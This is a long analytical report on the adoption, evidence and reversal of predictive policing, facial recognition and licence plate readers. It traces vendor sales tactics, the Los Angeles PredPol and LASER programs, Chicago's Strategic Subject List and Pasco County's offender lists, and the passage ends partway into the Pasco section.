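# What municipal bans and rollbacks of predictive policing reveal about resisting profitable AI

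## Police prediction, face search and plate readers: what they do and who profits

Predictive policing uses data analysis to pick out places, times or people for police attention before a crime happens. American police departments began using it in about 2010, and over the same years many also acquired face-matching software and cameras that read license plates. Private companies supply most of these systems. Some cities have since banned or cancelled them, and a few of those cities later lifted the ban or bought a similar system from another company.

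The term "predictive policing" spread in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), worked with federal officials on crime forecasting, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid seven police agencies to develop models in 2009 and backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. Stand-alone prediction products have mostly faded since then, and vendors now tend to include forecasting in larger packages with names like "real-time intelligence".

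### What goes in and what comes out

Place-based prediction software ranks small areas by forecast crime so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. It relies mostly on police records of past incidents and calls for service, each with a type, time and location. One early tool borrowed its method from earthquake science, based on the finding that certain property crimes raise the chance of similar ones nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Another also used the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, as speakers explained in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the proceedings of a two-day workshop. The software produces a map or a list of places for the coming shift.

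How police use the map matters a good deal. In a Philadelphia experiment that the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described at the workshop, researchers randomly assigned districts to tell officers about the predictions, send a marked car to the predicted area, or send an unmarked one. Property crime fell by 31 percent where marked cars went. Violent crime did not change under any response. Unmarked cars also went to predicted areas, so the forecast alone cannot explain the drop in property crime.

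Person-based prediction scores or ranks people by their expected risk of committing or suffering violence, using arrests, gang affiliations, social ties and earlier contacts with police. In Operation LASER, a Los Angeles program, people gained points for such things as an arrest with a handgun. Officers received pictures and details of the highest scorers and largely decided for themselves what to do when they met one.

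Police run a facial recognition search after an event, using a picture of someone they cannot name. London's Metropolitan Police take such images from security cameras, mobile phones and members of the public, and compare them with photographs of people previously held in custody. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest ones in the database. It returns one or more possible matches, and a human reviewer decides whether any is the right person. A search can turn up a lookalike even when the person in the picture is not in the database, so avoiding a misidentification depends heavily on that review and on what investigators do next.

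Live facial recognition works in the opposite direction, starting with a watchlist that police generally compile from custody photographs of wanted people, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). Cameras scan everyone who walks past, and the system alerts nearby officers when a face resembles one on the list. In Croydon, south London, police ran a six-month pilot from October 2025 with cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. It led to 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of use, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*.

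A license plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text and stores it with the time, the place and features such as the vehicle's type and color. Readers are mounted on light poles, bridges and patrol cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) describes two ways police use the data. The system can check each plate against a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alert an officer immediately if it matches. Police can also search the stored records later to work out where a car has been. Most of the controversy concerns this second use, because the records cover every driver who passed. CBS News reported that Denver had cameras at 70 intersections and that its police credited them with reducing auto theft.

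### How vendors sell them

Vendors mostly sell these systems by subscription. SoundThinking, a California company best known for its ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, also offers ResourceRouter, a place-based prediction product that directs officers to a spot on their beat and times their stay, often at 15 minutes. SoundThinking's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to investors, estimates that an average customer might pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year for ResourceRouter, generally depending on how many officers the city employs. The company calls its approach to existing customers "land and expand", meaning that a city starts with a limited area and adds to it. About 39 percent of ShotSpotter customers had expanded their coverage by the end of 2024.

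Renting the technology makes it cheap to adopt and easier to drop. Edmond, Oklahoma, paid $31,000 in 2023 for ten plate readers and the software to use them. Its police chief, J.D. Younger, told NonDoc that the contract expires every May, "so, in theory, there are outs", though he intended to keep it going. A city with a contract like this can end a deployment by not renewing, without a ban or a lawsuit.

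Police start using many of these systems before anyone outside the department has voted on them. The digital-rights group EFF, a long-standing opponent of police surveillance, described several ways this happens in February 2026. Free trials often escape the approval rules that apply to purchases. In Fall River, Massachusetts, the police decided against paying $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, and the company kept the service running for free. Grants can have a similar effect. Sumner, Washington, used a $50,000 grant to cover the first year of plate readers from Flock Safety, the largest vendor of such cameras, and then owed about $39,000 a year. Flock helps police departments find and apply for grants. EFF has an interest in making these practices look bad, but SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, supported the point about grants when it told investors that its sales staff help customers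 obtain state and federal money.

Police can also get technology through private donors. In 2007 the LAPD wanted software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Buying it the ordinary way would have required about a year of public meetings, a city council vote and possibly competitive bidding. Instead the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a charity that supports the department, asked the retailer Target for the money, bought the software and donated it. ProPublica, in *Private Donors Supply Spy Gear to Cops*, put Target's gift at $200,000 and found no record that the council voted on it. The foundation later gave the figure as $178,000. Researchers have counted more than 250 such foundations nationwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The foundation* (2023).

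Vendors give to these foundations too. In May 2019 the Los Angeles foundation asked the police for a list of their biggest suppliers so that it could seek sponsors for a fundraiser. Motorola Solutions, which held a large LAPD contract, became the event's main sponsor. The Los Angeles Times found no evidence that donations influenced contract decisions, and the foundation's director denied any exchange of favors. Although the city's police commission and council approve the foundation's gifts in public, the records show that they do so as a matter of routine and rarely learn who paid.

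A council can lose its vote on a contract if the price is low enough. Denver's council must approve any contract above $500,000. The city installed 111 Flock cameras in 2024 under an eight-month pilot. Mayor Mike Johnston's office proposed an extension, then asked the council to vote it down because of public backlash, and the council unanimously rejected it in May 2025. Over the summer the office signed a new contract with Flock for just under $500,000, Government Technology reported. In October it added five more months at no cost, and the cameras ran for about ten months after the council's vote.

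Some cities have tried to close these loopholes with surveillance oversight ordinances, which require public reports, a use policy and a council vote before police acquire surveillance technology.

### Who gains from adoption

Police departments like these tools because they extend officers' reach. Acosta's *Not a pattern I want to see continue* quotes a supporter at a Denver council meeting who called plate readers an "extraordinary asset" for closing the gap between the officers the city has and the officers it needs. A camera subscription avoids the years and large budget that hiring requires, and a grant or donation may cover the department's full cost for the first year.

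Flock's cameras give a mayor a visible, inexpensive response to crime, and the mayor can attach privacy rules to them. Denver7 reported that Johnston presented Denver's revised terms, which included a $100,000 fine for Flock each time it shared data with the federal government, as proof that a city could be tough on crime and protect civil liberties. Refusing the cameras carries a political risk that adopting them does not. The mayor of Norman, Oklahoma, recalled Flock arguing that criminals would learn the city had no cameras and come there because of it, according to 404 Media's *The Mayor Who Said No When Flock Came to Town*. An official who turns the cameras down can expect to hear that argument again after the next serious crime.

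The vendor gains recurring income. SoundThinking (2026) reported revenue of $104.1 million for 2025 and put its annual recurring revenue at $95.4 million as 2026 began. That income is steady but not necessarily profitable, and a year earlier the company had warned investors that it had been unprofitable in the past and might not stay profitable. It also depends on a few large customers. New York and Chicago together supplied a third of its revenue in 2024, so one big city's decision can hurt it. But when a product fails, the same sales team can offer existing customers the next one. When Geolitica (formerly PredPol), the market leader in place-based prediction, left the business in 2023, SoundThinking bought its main technology.

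### The police case

Police decided where to patrol long before they had software for it. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that when he joined the police 40 years ago, sergeants sent extra officers wherever they thought trouble was likely. He said that even an imperfect algorithm improves on a hunch nobody can inspect. Crime clusters in a small number of places, and R Street counts concentrating patrols there among the best-supported practices in criminology. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, added that police would keep using data to allocate officers even if predictive algorithms disappeared.

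The case for matching technologies rests on concrete results. Plate readers can help find stolen cars and missing people, as Finklea (2024) noted in *Law Enforcement and Technology*. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from a year of deployments in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. The force scanned more than three million faces and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, or about ten people. Eight in ten of the false alerts concerned Black people, BBC News reported in *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Both statements can be true with only ten cases, and neither shows whether the system is fair.

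These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because an arrest count does not show how many of the same people the police would have caught anyway. The force also said that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 percent during the pilot, but that is a comparison with the year before and cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. Place-based prediction has had stricter tests. Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of it and found only six that combined randomization with a real-world experiment. Their effects ranged from none to moderate.

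The main objection to predictive policing is that it relies on police records, which show where officers have looked for crime as well as where crime occurred. If the software sends patrols to a neighborhood, they make more stops and arrests there, the new records enter the model, and the neighborhood stays near the top of the list whatever the underlying level of crime. R Street takes this objection seriously but puts the tools in the category "adopt with caution" rather than rejecting them. The worry about plate readers is misuse of the stored records, which officers have used for private ends, including stalking. Congress has passed no law specifically governing police use of plate readers, and state rules vary widely, so cities make many of the decisions.

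### Reversals, pre-emptive bans and repairs

News that a city has "dropped" a police system can mean very different things, depending on what ended, who decided, what triggered the decision, what replaced the system, and whether the decision still stands in December 2026.

Denver stopped using Flock's cameras on March 31, 2026, but it continued to use plate readers. The council had voted against the Flock contract the previous May, but the cameras stayed up until the mayor's last extension ran out. The trigger was public alarm over who could see the data and over possible ties to federal immigration enforcement, as Axios reported in *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal* (2025). On the day the cameras came down, the council voted seven to six to approve a $150,000 contract with another vendor, Axon, for 50 plate readers, according to The Denver Gazette (2026).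 This is substitution, the replacement of one system with another that does much the same work. The outcome is provisional because the Axon contract runs for only one year.

Denver's break with Flock was still a reversal, meaning the end of a system's use, whether by ban, cancellation, non-renewal or court order. A pre-emptive ban is a law against a system that the city is not using when the law passes. It may do a lot of good later, but it is poor evidence that a city can give up something its police already rely on, because passing it takes no tool away from detectives and no customer away from a vendor. Norman did not go as far as a ban. All nine council members declined to buy Flock cameras before the city had any, and the company's cameras have since appeared on land in and around Norman that the council does not control.

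A repair changes the rules for a system but keeps it running, so it can stop a real abuse without reducing the vendor's income. In Dunwoody, Georgia, residents learned that Flock employees had opened cameras inside a community center, including in the pool area and a gymnastics room. The city's agreement had allowed the company to use its camera network for sales demonstrations. In April 2026 the council approved a new agreement that dropped that provision but kept the cameras, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). Oklahoma City made a similar choice in August 2026, when its council renewed with Flock and added rules on how investigators may use the data. One councilman who supported the cameras said police had recovered his stolen car. No resident at the meeting spoke in favor of renewal, according to Oklahoma City Free Press'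 *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*.

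## Los Angeles: an audit, a campaign and the end of PredPol and LASER

The Los Angeles police gave up two prediction programs in about a year, Operation LASER in 2019 and PredPol in April 2020. No council vote or court order forced either decision. LASER ranked people and places, while PredPol, which the department had helped create, made predictions only about places. As chief, Bratton sent a lieutenant to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to look for research that police could use, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The lieutenant found Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist whose early work modeled how ancient people settled the Tibetan plateau. Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler built a crime-forecasting algorithm with help from the department's burglary detectives, then founded a company to sell it.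 The National Science Foundation put more than $1.7 million into the academic research, and investors put $3.7 million into the company.

### PredPol's formula

PredPol's software divided a city into squares about the size of a block and estimated how much crime to expect in each. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, gave the formula:

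λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in square n at time t.
- μₙ is the square's background rate, estimated from its crimes over the past 365 days.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in that square. The sum Σ has one term for each such crime before time t.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.
- ω sets how quickly that effect fades.

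Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately adds θ times ω, or 0.02, which triples the expected rate to 0.03. About half of that increase is left after a week, and almost none after a month.

Nobody can observe which burglaries "set off" others, so the software had to infer it. It started with a guess at the parameters, calculated how likely each crime was to be an aftershock, used those likelihoods to improve the guess, and repeated these steps until the estimates barely changed. Then it ranked the squares and put the top 20 on a map for each shift. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time.

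The background rate seems to have mattered more than the aftershocks. In the LAPD's Southwest division, 97 percent of the software's boxes came up again the next day and 62 percent were still there a month later, compared with 27 and 3 percent of the boxes a human analyst chose. The software mostly sent officers back to the same blocks, although its designers meant it to follow fast-moving crime.

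### How LASER chose places and people

LASER stood for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumors. The program began in the Newton area in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the Los Angeles Police Department's 21 areas by 2018, with about $900,000 in federal grants. The fullest account of how it worked is *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General.

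To choose a LASER zone, analysts mapped violent and gun-related incidents and drew a box around the densest cluster, favoring busy commercial streets. The local commander could accept, change or reject the box. Zones were meant to last at least nine months, and officers spent spare time in them to be visible. They also identified "anchor points", places such as a liquor store or a park that they linked to the crime.

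To choose people, analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after stopping someone. They then gave each candidate a score.

| Factor | Points at the start | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on record | 5 for each arrest in the past two years |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident in the past two years |
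| "Quality police contacts" in the past two years | 1 each | 1 each |

Under the 2017 rules, a gang member on parole with two recent violent-crime arrests, one gun incident and three police contacts scored 28. The 12 highest scorers in each area became its "chronic offenders". Analysts used Palantir's software to produce a bulletin on each one for officers, with an approved warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Officers might then send a letter, knock on the door or check whether the person was obeying parole terms.

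### The field trial

The best evidence for PredPol came from an experiment that Mohler and colleagues ran in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift. A random draw decided which set went to the officers, who did not know that the boxes came from two sources. The trial covered 510 days and three crimes: burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

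The software forecast crime better than analysts did. In Southwest, on days when officers did not have the map being tested, 4.7 percent of the target crimes fell inside the software's boxes and 2.1 percent inside the analyst's. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1 percent. In Kent, England, the figures were 9.8 percent for the software and 6.8 percent for an analyst in one district, and 6.8 and 4.0 percent in another.

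The evidence that the patrols reduced crime is weaker. The researchers compared each day's crime count with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days when officers used the software's map, 1,000 extra minutes were associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that was 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 percent. On days when they used the analyst's map, the estimated reduction was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

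The trial randomly assigned officers either the software's boxes or the analyst's, but it did not control how long they stayed in them. Officers visited the boxes between radio calls, so a day with a lot of crime may have left them little time to do so, which could produce some of the pattern. Total crime in the Foothill division was almost identical on the two kinds of day, with 346 target crimes over 62 software days and 347 over 62 analyst days. Counts that small could easily hide an effect of the size the researchers estimated, so the trial does not show that PredPol failed. However, its headline result rests on a correlation.

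Small squares make this problem hard to avoid. Ratcliffe (2020) reported that the small squares also limited the statistical power of the Philadelphia experiment. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe tested alternative designs and found only one with acceptable power, which used larger patrol areas with more property crime.

The paper on the Los Angeles trial had seven authors, all with a stake in the result. Mohler and Brantingham had founded PredPol, three others sat on its advisory board, and the remaining two worked for the police forces in the study. The consulting firm that evaluated LASER also had a stake, since it had helped design the program and received about $413,000 of the grant money. It credited LASER with cutting homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The Office of the Inspector General knew of no later study of LASER in Newton or anywhere else.

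### How often the predictions came true

No outside check appeared until *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology. The article compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police there between February and December 2018. It left out boxes that officers had visited, since their presence might have prevented a crime. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a success rate below half a percent.

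The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that 0.6 percent of the software's predictions for robbery and aggravated assault came true, as did 0.1 percent of those for burglary. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it was forecasting, or about 10 percent, which The Markup judged slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

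These numbers sound worse than they are. By the same measure, the software in the Los Angeles trial was right about 1 percent of the time (46 hits from roughly 4,680 boxes in the Southwest test), and the analyst about 0.4 percent. Very few blocks have a burglary in any given 12 hours, so almost every forecast this specific will be wrong, whoever makes it. A fairer test is whether patrols that follow the map prevent more crime than patrols that don't.

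Evidence from Plainfield can't answer that question, because its police hardly used the product. The city paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Officers visited 129 of 23,760 boxes, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. "That's why we ended up getting rid of it," Captain David Guarino told The Markup. The company's website still carried praise from a former Plainfield sergeant, who wrote of training more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

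### Where the predictions fell

The Markup had already worked with the technology site Gizmodo on a larger study of who lived where the software sent police. The data came from an unsecured server linked from the LAPD's website. The Markup (2021) analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 police agencies and compared them with census figures for small neighborhoods. In 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighborhoods than of the whole jurisdiction, and the same was true of low-income households in 27. In one mostly White neighborhood in Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino.

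The study measured which areas the software flagged, not what officers did there. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days the software flagged them as on days it did not. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said residents reported more crime in the places with more boxes. The Office of the Inspector General also cited a second paper from the Los Angeles trial, which found no significant difference in the proportion of minority arrests when officers used the algorithm's boxes instead of the analyst's.

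That comparison shows only that the software was no worse than the existing practice, which might itself be unfair. In a 2018 paper, a team led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The team also devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly between groups but was somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company did not adopt this version because it would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

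### The feedback loop

Patrols can skew the police records that the software relies on. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, and residents of each report 5 crimes a week. By chance, the first area starts with 51 crimes on record and the second with 50. The software sends the patrol to the area with more recorded crime, where officers find 3 unreported crimes a week. The first area then gains 8 records a week and the second gains 5, so the patrol never goes to the second. After a year, the first area has 467 crimes on record, about 50% more than the second area's 310.

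In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Estimates from health data suggested that drug use was about equally common among Black and White residents. But the algorithm would have sent police to places where they would target Black people at roughly twice the rate of White people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

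*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police records as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each of two areas. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. If the two areas have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the records never reliably show that the crime rates are equal. If the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second area eventually gets every patrol.

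That extreme result assumes that all the data come from officers' own discoveries. Residents report crimes no matter where officers patrol, and their reports weaken the loop considerably. In the 10-and-11-percent example, the second area has 52.4 percent of the crime. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 53.6 percent of the patrols if discoveries and residents' reports carry equal weight, and 62.4 percent if discoveries carry nine-tenths of the weight.

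PredPol's defense was that it used crimes reported by victims, not arrests. This is a fairly good defense for Los Angeles, because the LAPD used the software only for vehicle theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles, which officers rarely discover themselves. Without the 3 discovered crimes, the two areas in the first example each gain 5 records a week, so their totals never diverge.

It works less well elsewhere. Police and outside experts told The Markup that the data feed also included incidents that officers had reported. Four agencies used the software to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice. A forecast built on victims' reports can also be skewed, even if no patrol ever acts on the forecast, because reporting is uneven. Federal surveys found that victims reported only 40 percent of violent crimes in 2020, and that White victims of violence were less likely to go to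 the police than Black or Latino victims.

### The campaign and the audit

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, led the opposition to both programs. It used records requests and lawsuits to get documents from the department. Courthouse News reported that the coalition argued, in testimony and in a 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, that the programs relied on data gathered through racial profiling.

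In July 2018 the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, held a special meeting on data-driven policing. The coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union gave presentations. Soon afterwards the department told its areas to stop adding to the chronic-offender database, and in August it suspended that part of LASER. The commission then ordered its inspector general, Mark Smith, to review LASER and PredPol. CNN (2019) attributed the review to community backlash.

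Smith's review, dated March 12, 2019, described a program with few working rules. The database held 637 people. Of those with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrests involving a gun. In total, 112 people had no points, apparently because some areas had ignored the scoring system and taken names from detectives or patrol officers. Latino people made up 53 percent of the active list and Black people 31 percent, close to their shares of arrests for violent crime. Being on the list led to little or no recorded contact with police for most people. Officers doing parole or probation checks failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time.

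The records on places were no better. Half of the police hours logged in LASER zones in 2018 came from parked, empty cars, and three of the zones had police buildings inside them. Violent crime fell by 5 percent in the zones and by 4 percent outside them. For PredPol, one tracking system recorded officers in the Harbor area spending 9 hours in the boxes over a year, while another recorded 373. In January 2019 police cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and 74 percent of those lasted less than a minute. Smith could not tell whether either program reduced crime.

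These findings undercut some of the critics' claims as well as the department's. Officers who drive through a box in 30 seconds are unlikely to deter a thief, but they are also unlikely to harass residents or find the extra crimes that would sustain a feedback loop.

Smith's review called for written rules, a way for people to appeal their place on the list, better data and independent evaluation, but it did not recommend ending either program. This report classifies those changes as a repair, and the department was already drafting a narrower version of the offender program. But in April Chief Michel Moore sent the commission a five-page memo that scrapped the program. Police Magazine (2019) and the Associated Press (2019) both described the change as a response to the audit and to privacy groups. Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* (2019) reports that Moore still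 defended parts of the department's approach at the commission's April 9 meeting, which protesters interrupted several times.

### Why PredPol ended a year later

The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, about a year after the audit, and said a tight budget had forced the decision. The Markup reported that explanation alongside the audit's failure to establish that the software worked and a protest by the coalition at a commission meeting, where one sign read "Crime Data Is Racist".

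The budget explanation is odd because the Office of the Inspector General had reported in March 2019 that the company was giving PredPol to the department for free, apart from indirect costs such as maintaining a dashboard. Either the company was about to charge for it, or the savings were in those indirect costs. In both cases the department was deciding whether PredPol was worth paying for, and after nine years it had no convincing evidence that it was.

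The campaign was probably the deciding factor in ending LASER. The department suspended the offender list after the public meeting and seven months before the audit appeared. The audit then gave the chief detailed grounds for ending the program, although the audit's author had proposed fixing it. The list was also easier to campaign against than a map, because it named people and the department could not explain why some of them were on it.

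For PredPol, the lack of proven benefit probably mattered more than the protests. Police in other cities were giving it up too, including some where local activists had never heard of it. A lieutenant in Milpitas, California, called it "time consuming and impractical" in 2014, a year after the city signed up. By late 2021 only 15 of the 38 agencies in The Markup's study were still customers, and two of those had stopped using it. In Los Angeles, the coalition's pressure still helped bring about the audit that documented the lack of evidence. The budget then gave the department a reason to drop PredPol without conceding anything about race.

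The courts played little part in ending the use of the software, partly because defendants had no way of knowing about it. None of the 38 agencies could identify an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. The national associations of defense lawyers and prosecutors knew of no trial that involved a prediction.

### What came next

The department still intended to use data to direct patrols. It had told the inspector general that it planned to move to "precision policing", which combines intensive crime analysis with more contact with residents. Its analysts had mapped recent crimes by hand long before PredPol, and they could still do so without the software. Both reversals were administrative decisions, so a later chief could try something similar without repealing a law.

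In 2020 more than 1,400 mathematicians signed a letter that singled out PredPol and urged colleagues not to work with police. Santa Cruz, PredPol's home city, banned predictive policing that June. The company renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021 and shifted toward software for managing and monitoring patrols. MacDonald now called "predictive policing" a misnomer. When Geolitica pitched to San Ramon, California, in 2022, it included automated patrol guidance only in the most expensive of three packages, and the city bought the cheapest.

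When Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, SoundThinking took on its engineers, got some of its technology and moved its customers to ResourceRouter. Sam Klepper, a SoundThinking executive, told The Markup that the deal did not include the code for predicting crime. SoundThinking had less need of that code because it had bought HunchLab, a PredPol competitor, in 2018. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, had expected larger companies to absorb the technology in this way. "They're just not going to call it predictive policing," he told The Markup in 2021.

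## Chicago and Pasco County: lists of people expected to offend

Police in Chicago and in Pasco County, Florida, ranked people on a larger scale than Los Angeles did with LASER's offender scores. Police in Durham, England, did something similar with people they had arrested. A university built Chicago's system with federal grants, and the Pasco sheriff's office devised its own, so no company stood to lose a contract if either program closed. Both programs still continued well after damaging evidence about them came out.

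### How Chicago scored people

The Chicago Police Department began its Strategic Subject List in 2012 with researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. They wanted to find people likely to be involved in a shooting, as either the shooter or the victim.

The first version relied on earlier research linking a person's risk of being killed to ties with homicide victims. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the model had only two inputs. A "first-degree link" meant that police had arrested the person with someone who later became a homicide victim. A "second-degree link" meant that police had arrested the person with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model added up each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which risk rose faster as links accumulated. For people with many links,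 the curve produced odds thousands of times those of the general public. The curve's shape probably exaggerated these odds, so the scores stopped at "500+".

In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people. Each district was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers and everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters staff used their own judgment about whom to include.

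Later versions had more inputs and covered far more people. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists those in the fifth version:

- how often the person had been shot, or been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- arrests for violence, weapons and drugs
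- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime

The sixth version, introduced in January 2019 under a new name, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into tiers. Both versions estimated risk over the next 18 months.

Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Even a driver arrested for speeding could have one. The department gave identification numbers to arrestees but not to victims, so it could not score a gunshot victim with no arrests. ABC7 Chicago reported that 1,400 people were at the top of the list at one point.

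### What officers did with the scores

Commanders in the 2013 pilot got the names but almost no instructions. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, conducted 43 interviews across all 22 police districts. The list never came up in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations they watched at the department's crime-strategy meetings. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on the list, at home or when they happened to see them. In one district, the commander and someone from a nonprofit visited people to warn them they were in danger and connect them with services.

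The department later also used the scores to help decide who received a "custom notification", a visit that offered social services but could also expose the person to harsher charges after another arrest. Commanders could count a score among ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports, so a prosecutor might see a high score that came partly from the person having been shot. Police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and the state's attorney had all received some of them.

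### RAND's evaluation

Choosing people for the list at random would have allowed the cleanest test, but the department refused. Saunders and colleagues could instead build a comparison group, because headquarters' loose selection had left off many people with scores similar to those on the list. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list, and weighted them to resemble the list in age, race, arrest history and earlier contact with police. The weighted group provided about as much statistical information as 273 people. Its risk scores were still somewhat lower than the list's, so the researchers adjusted for that separately.

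| Outcome over the following year | Likelihood for people on the list, relative to similar people off it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any weapon-related outcome | 1.18 | No |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot or killed. The one significant result, a difference in arrests for shootings, rests on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. Police had more contact with people on the list, but the extra contact did not account for the arrests. The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That may have helped solve some cases, but the pilot was meant to prevent shootings. The researchers doubted that the list had provoked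 violence, but they could not rule it out, partly because four of the nine arrests had no recorded shooting date.

Homicides in Chicago had begun to decline before the list existed. They fell by about four per month after it appeared, but the researchers found similar drops when they repeated the calculation with false start dates as early as October 2012.

The forecasts were better than chance but of little practical use. Of the 426 people on the list, three (0.7 percent) were killed within a year, compared with 0.4 percent of the 17,754 others with links to victims. The city had 405 homicides in that time, so police would have prevented fewer than 1 percent of them even if they had perfectly protected everyone on the list.

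The study tested the first model in a pilot where most commanders did very little, so it can't show whether the idea was bad or just poorly carried out. When RAND published its results, the department replied that it was already using version five. The model's developers said that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If so, the forecasts had become much better, but police still had no evidence that acting on them prevented violence. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two through five. If a department replaces its model faster than anyone can test it, it can always dismiss bad results as out of date.

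### The grant runs out

Chicago kept scoring people for three more years. In August 2019 the department told the inspector general that it intended to shut the program down, and it did so on November 1, a month after the program's federal funding ended. The department had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models, and as late as January 2019 it had no plan for continuing without that money. In August it did not have a copy of the algorithm, which the university still held.

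The expiring grant is the most direct explanation for the shutdown. To continue, the department would have had to find money, staff and the code for a program with no proven benefit. Outside pressure probably made it less willing to try. The inspector general's office was questioning agencies about the scores by April 2019, and the ACLU of Illinois pointed to years of public criticism. The office's advisory came out in January 2020, too late to have caused the decision.

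It described a program that the department had barely maintained. The scores had not changed between August 2016 and January 2019. They counted arrests even when the person was never convicted, and some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. One district commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data showed that 16 percent were confirmed members.

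The inspector general recommended deleting the scores and telling outside agencies that the program was over, but also explained how to run a better one. The department said it might build another. As in Los Angeles, a later chief could undo the decision to end the program. The custom notifications continued without the scores.

### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, north of Tampa, in 2011 and promised to stop crime before it happened. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation by McGrory and Bedi (2020), gives the fullest account of what followed. By 2020 the sheriff's intelligence section had 30 employees and a budget of $2.8 million.

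The office's algorithm gave people points for each arrest, even if the charges were later dropped, and for being a suspect. It raised the scores of people who missed court dates, violated probation or appeared in at least five police reports, including as a witness or victim. Every three months the computer produced a pool of names, and analysts chose 100 "prolific offenders" from it by hand.

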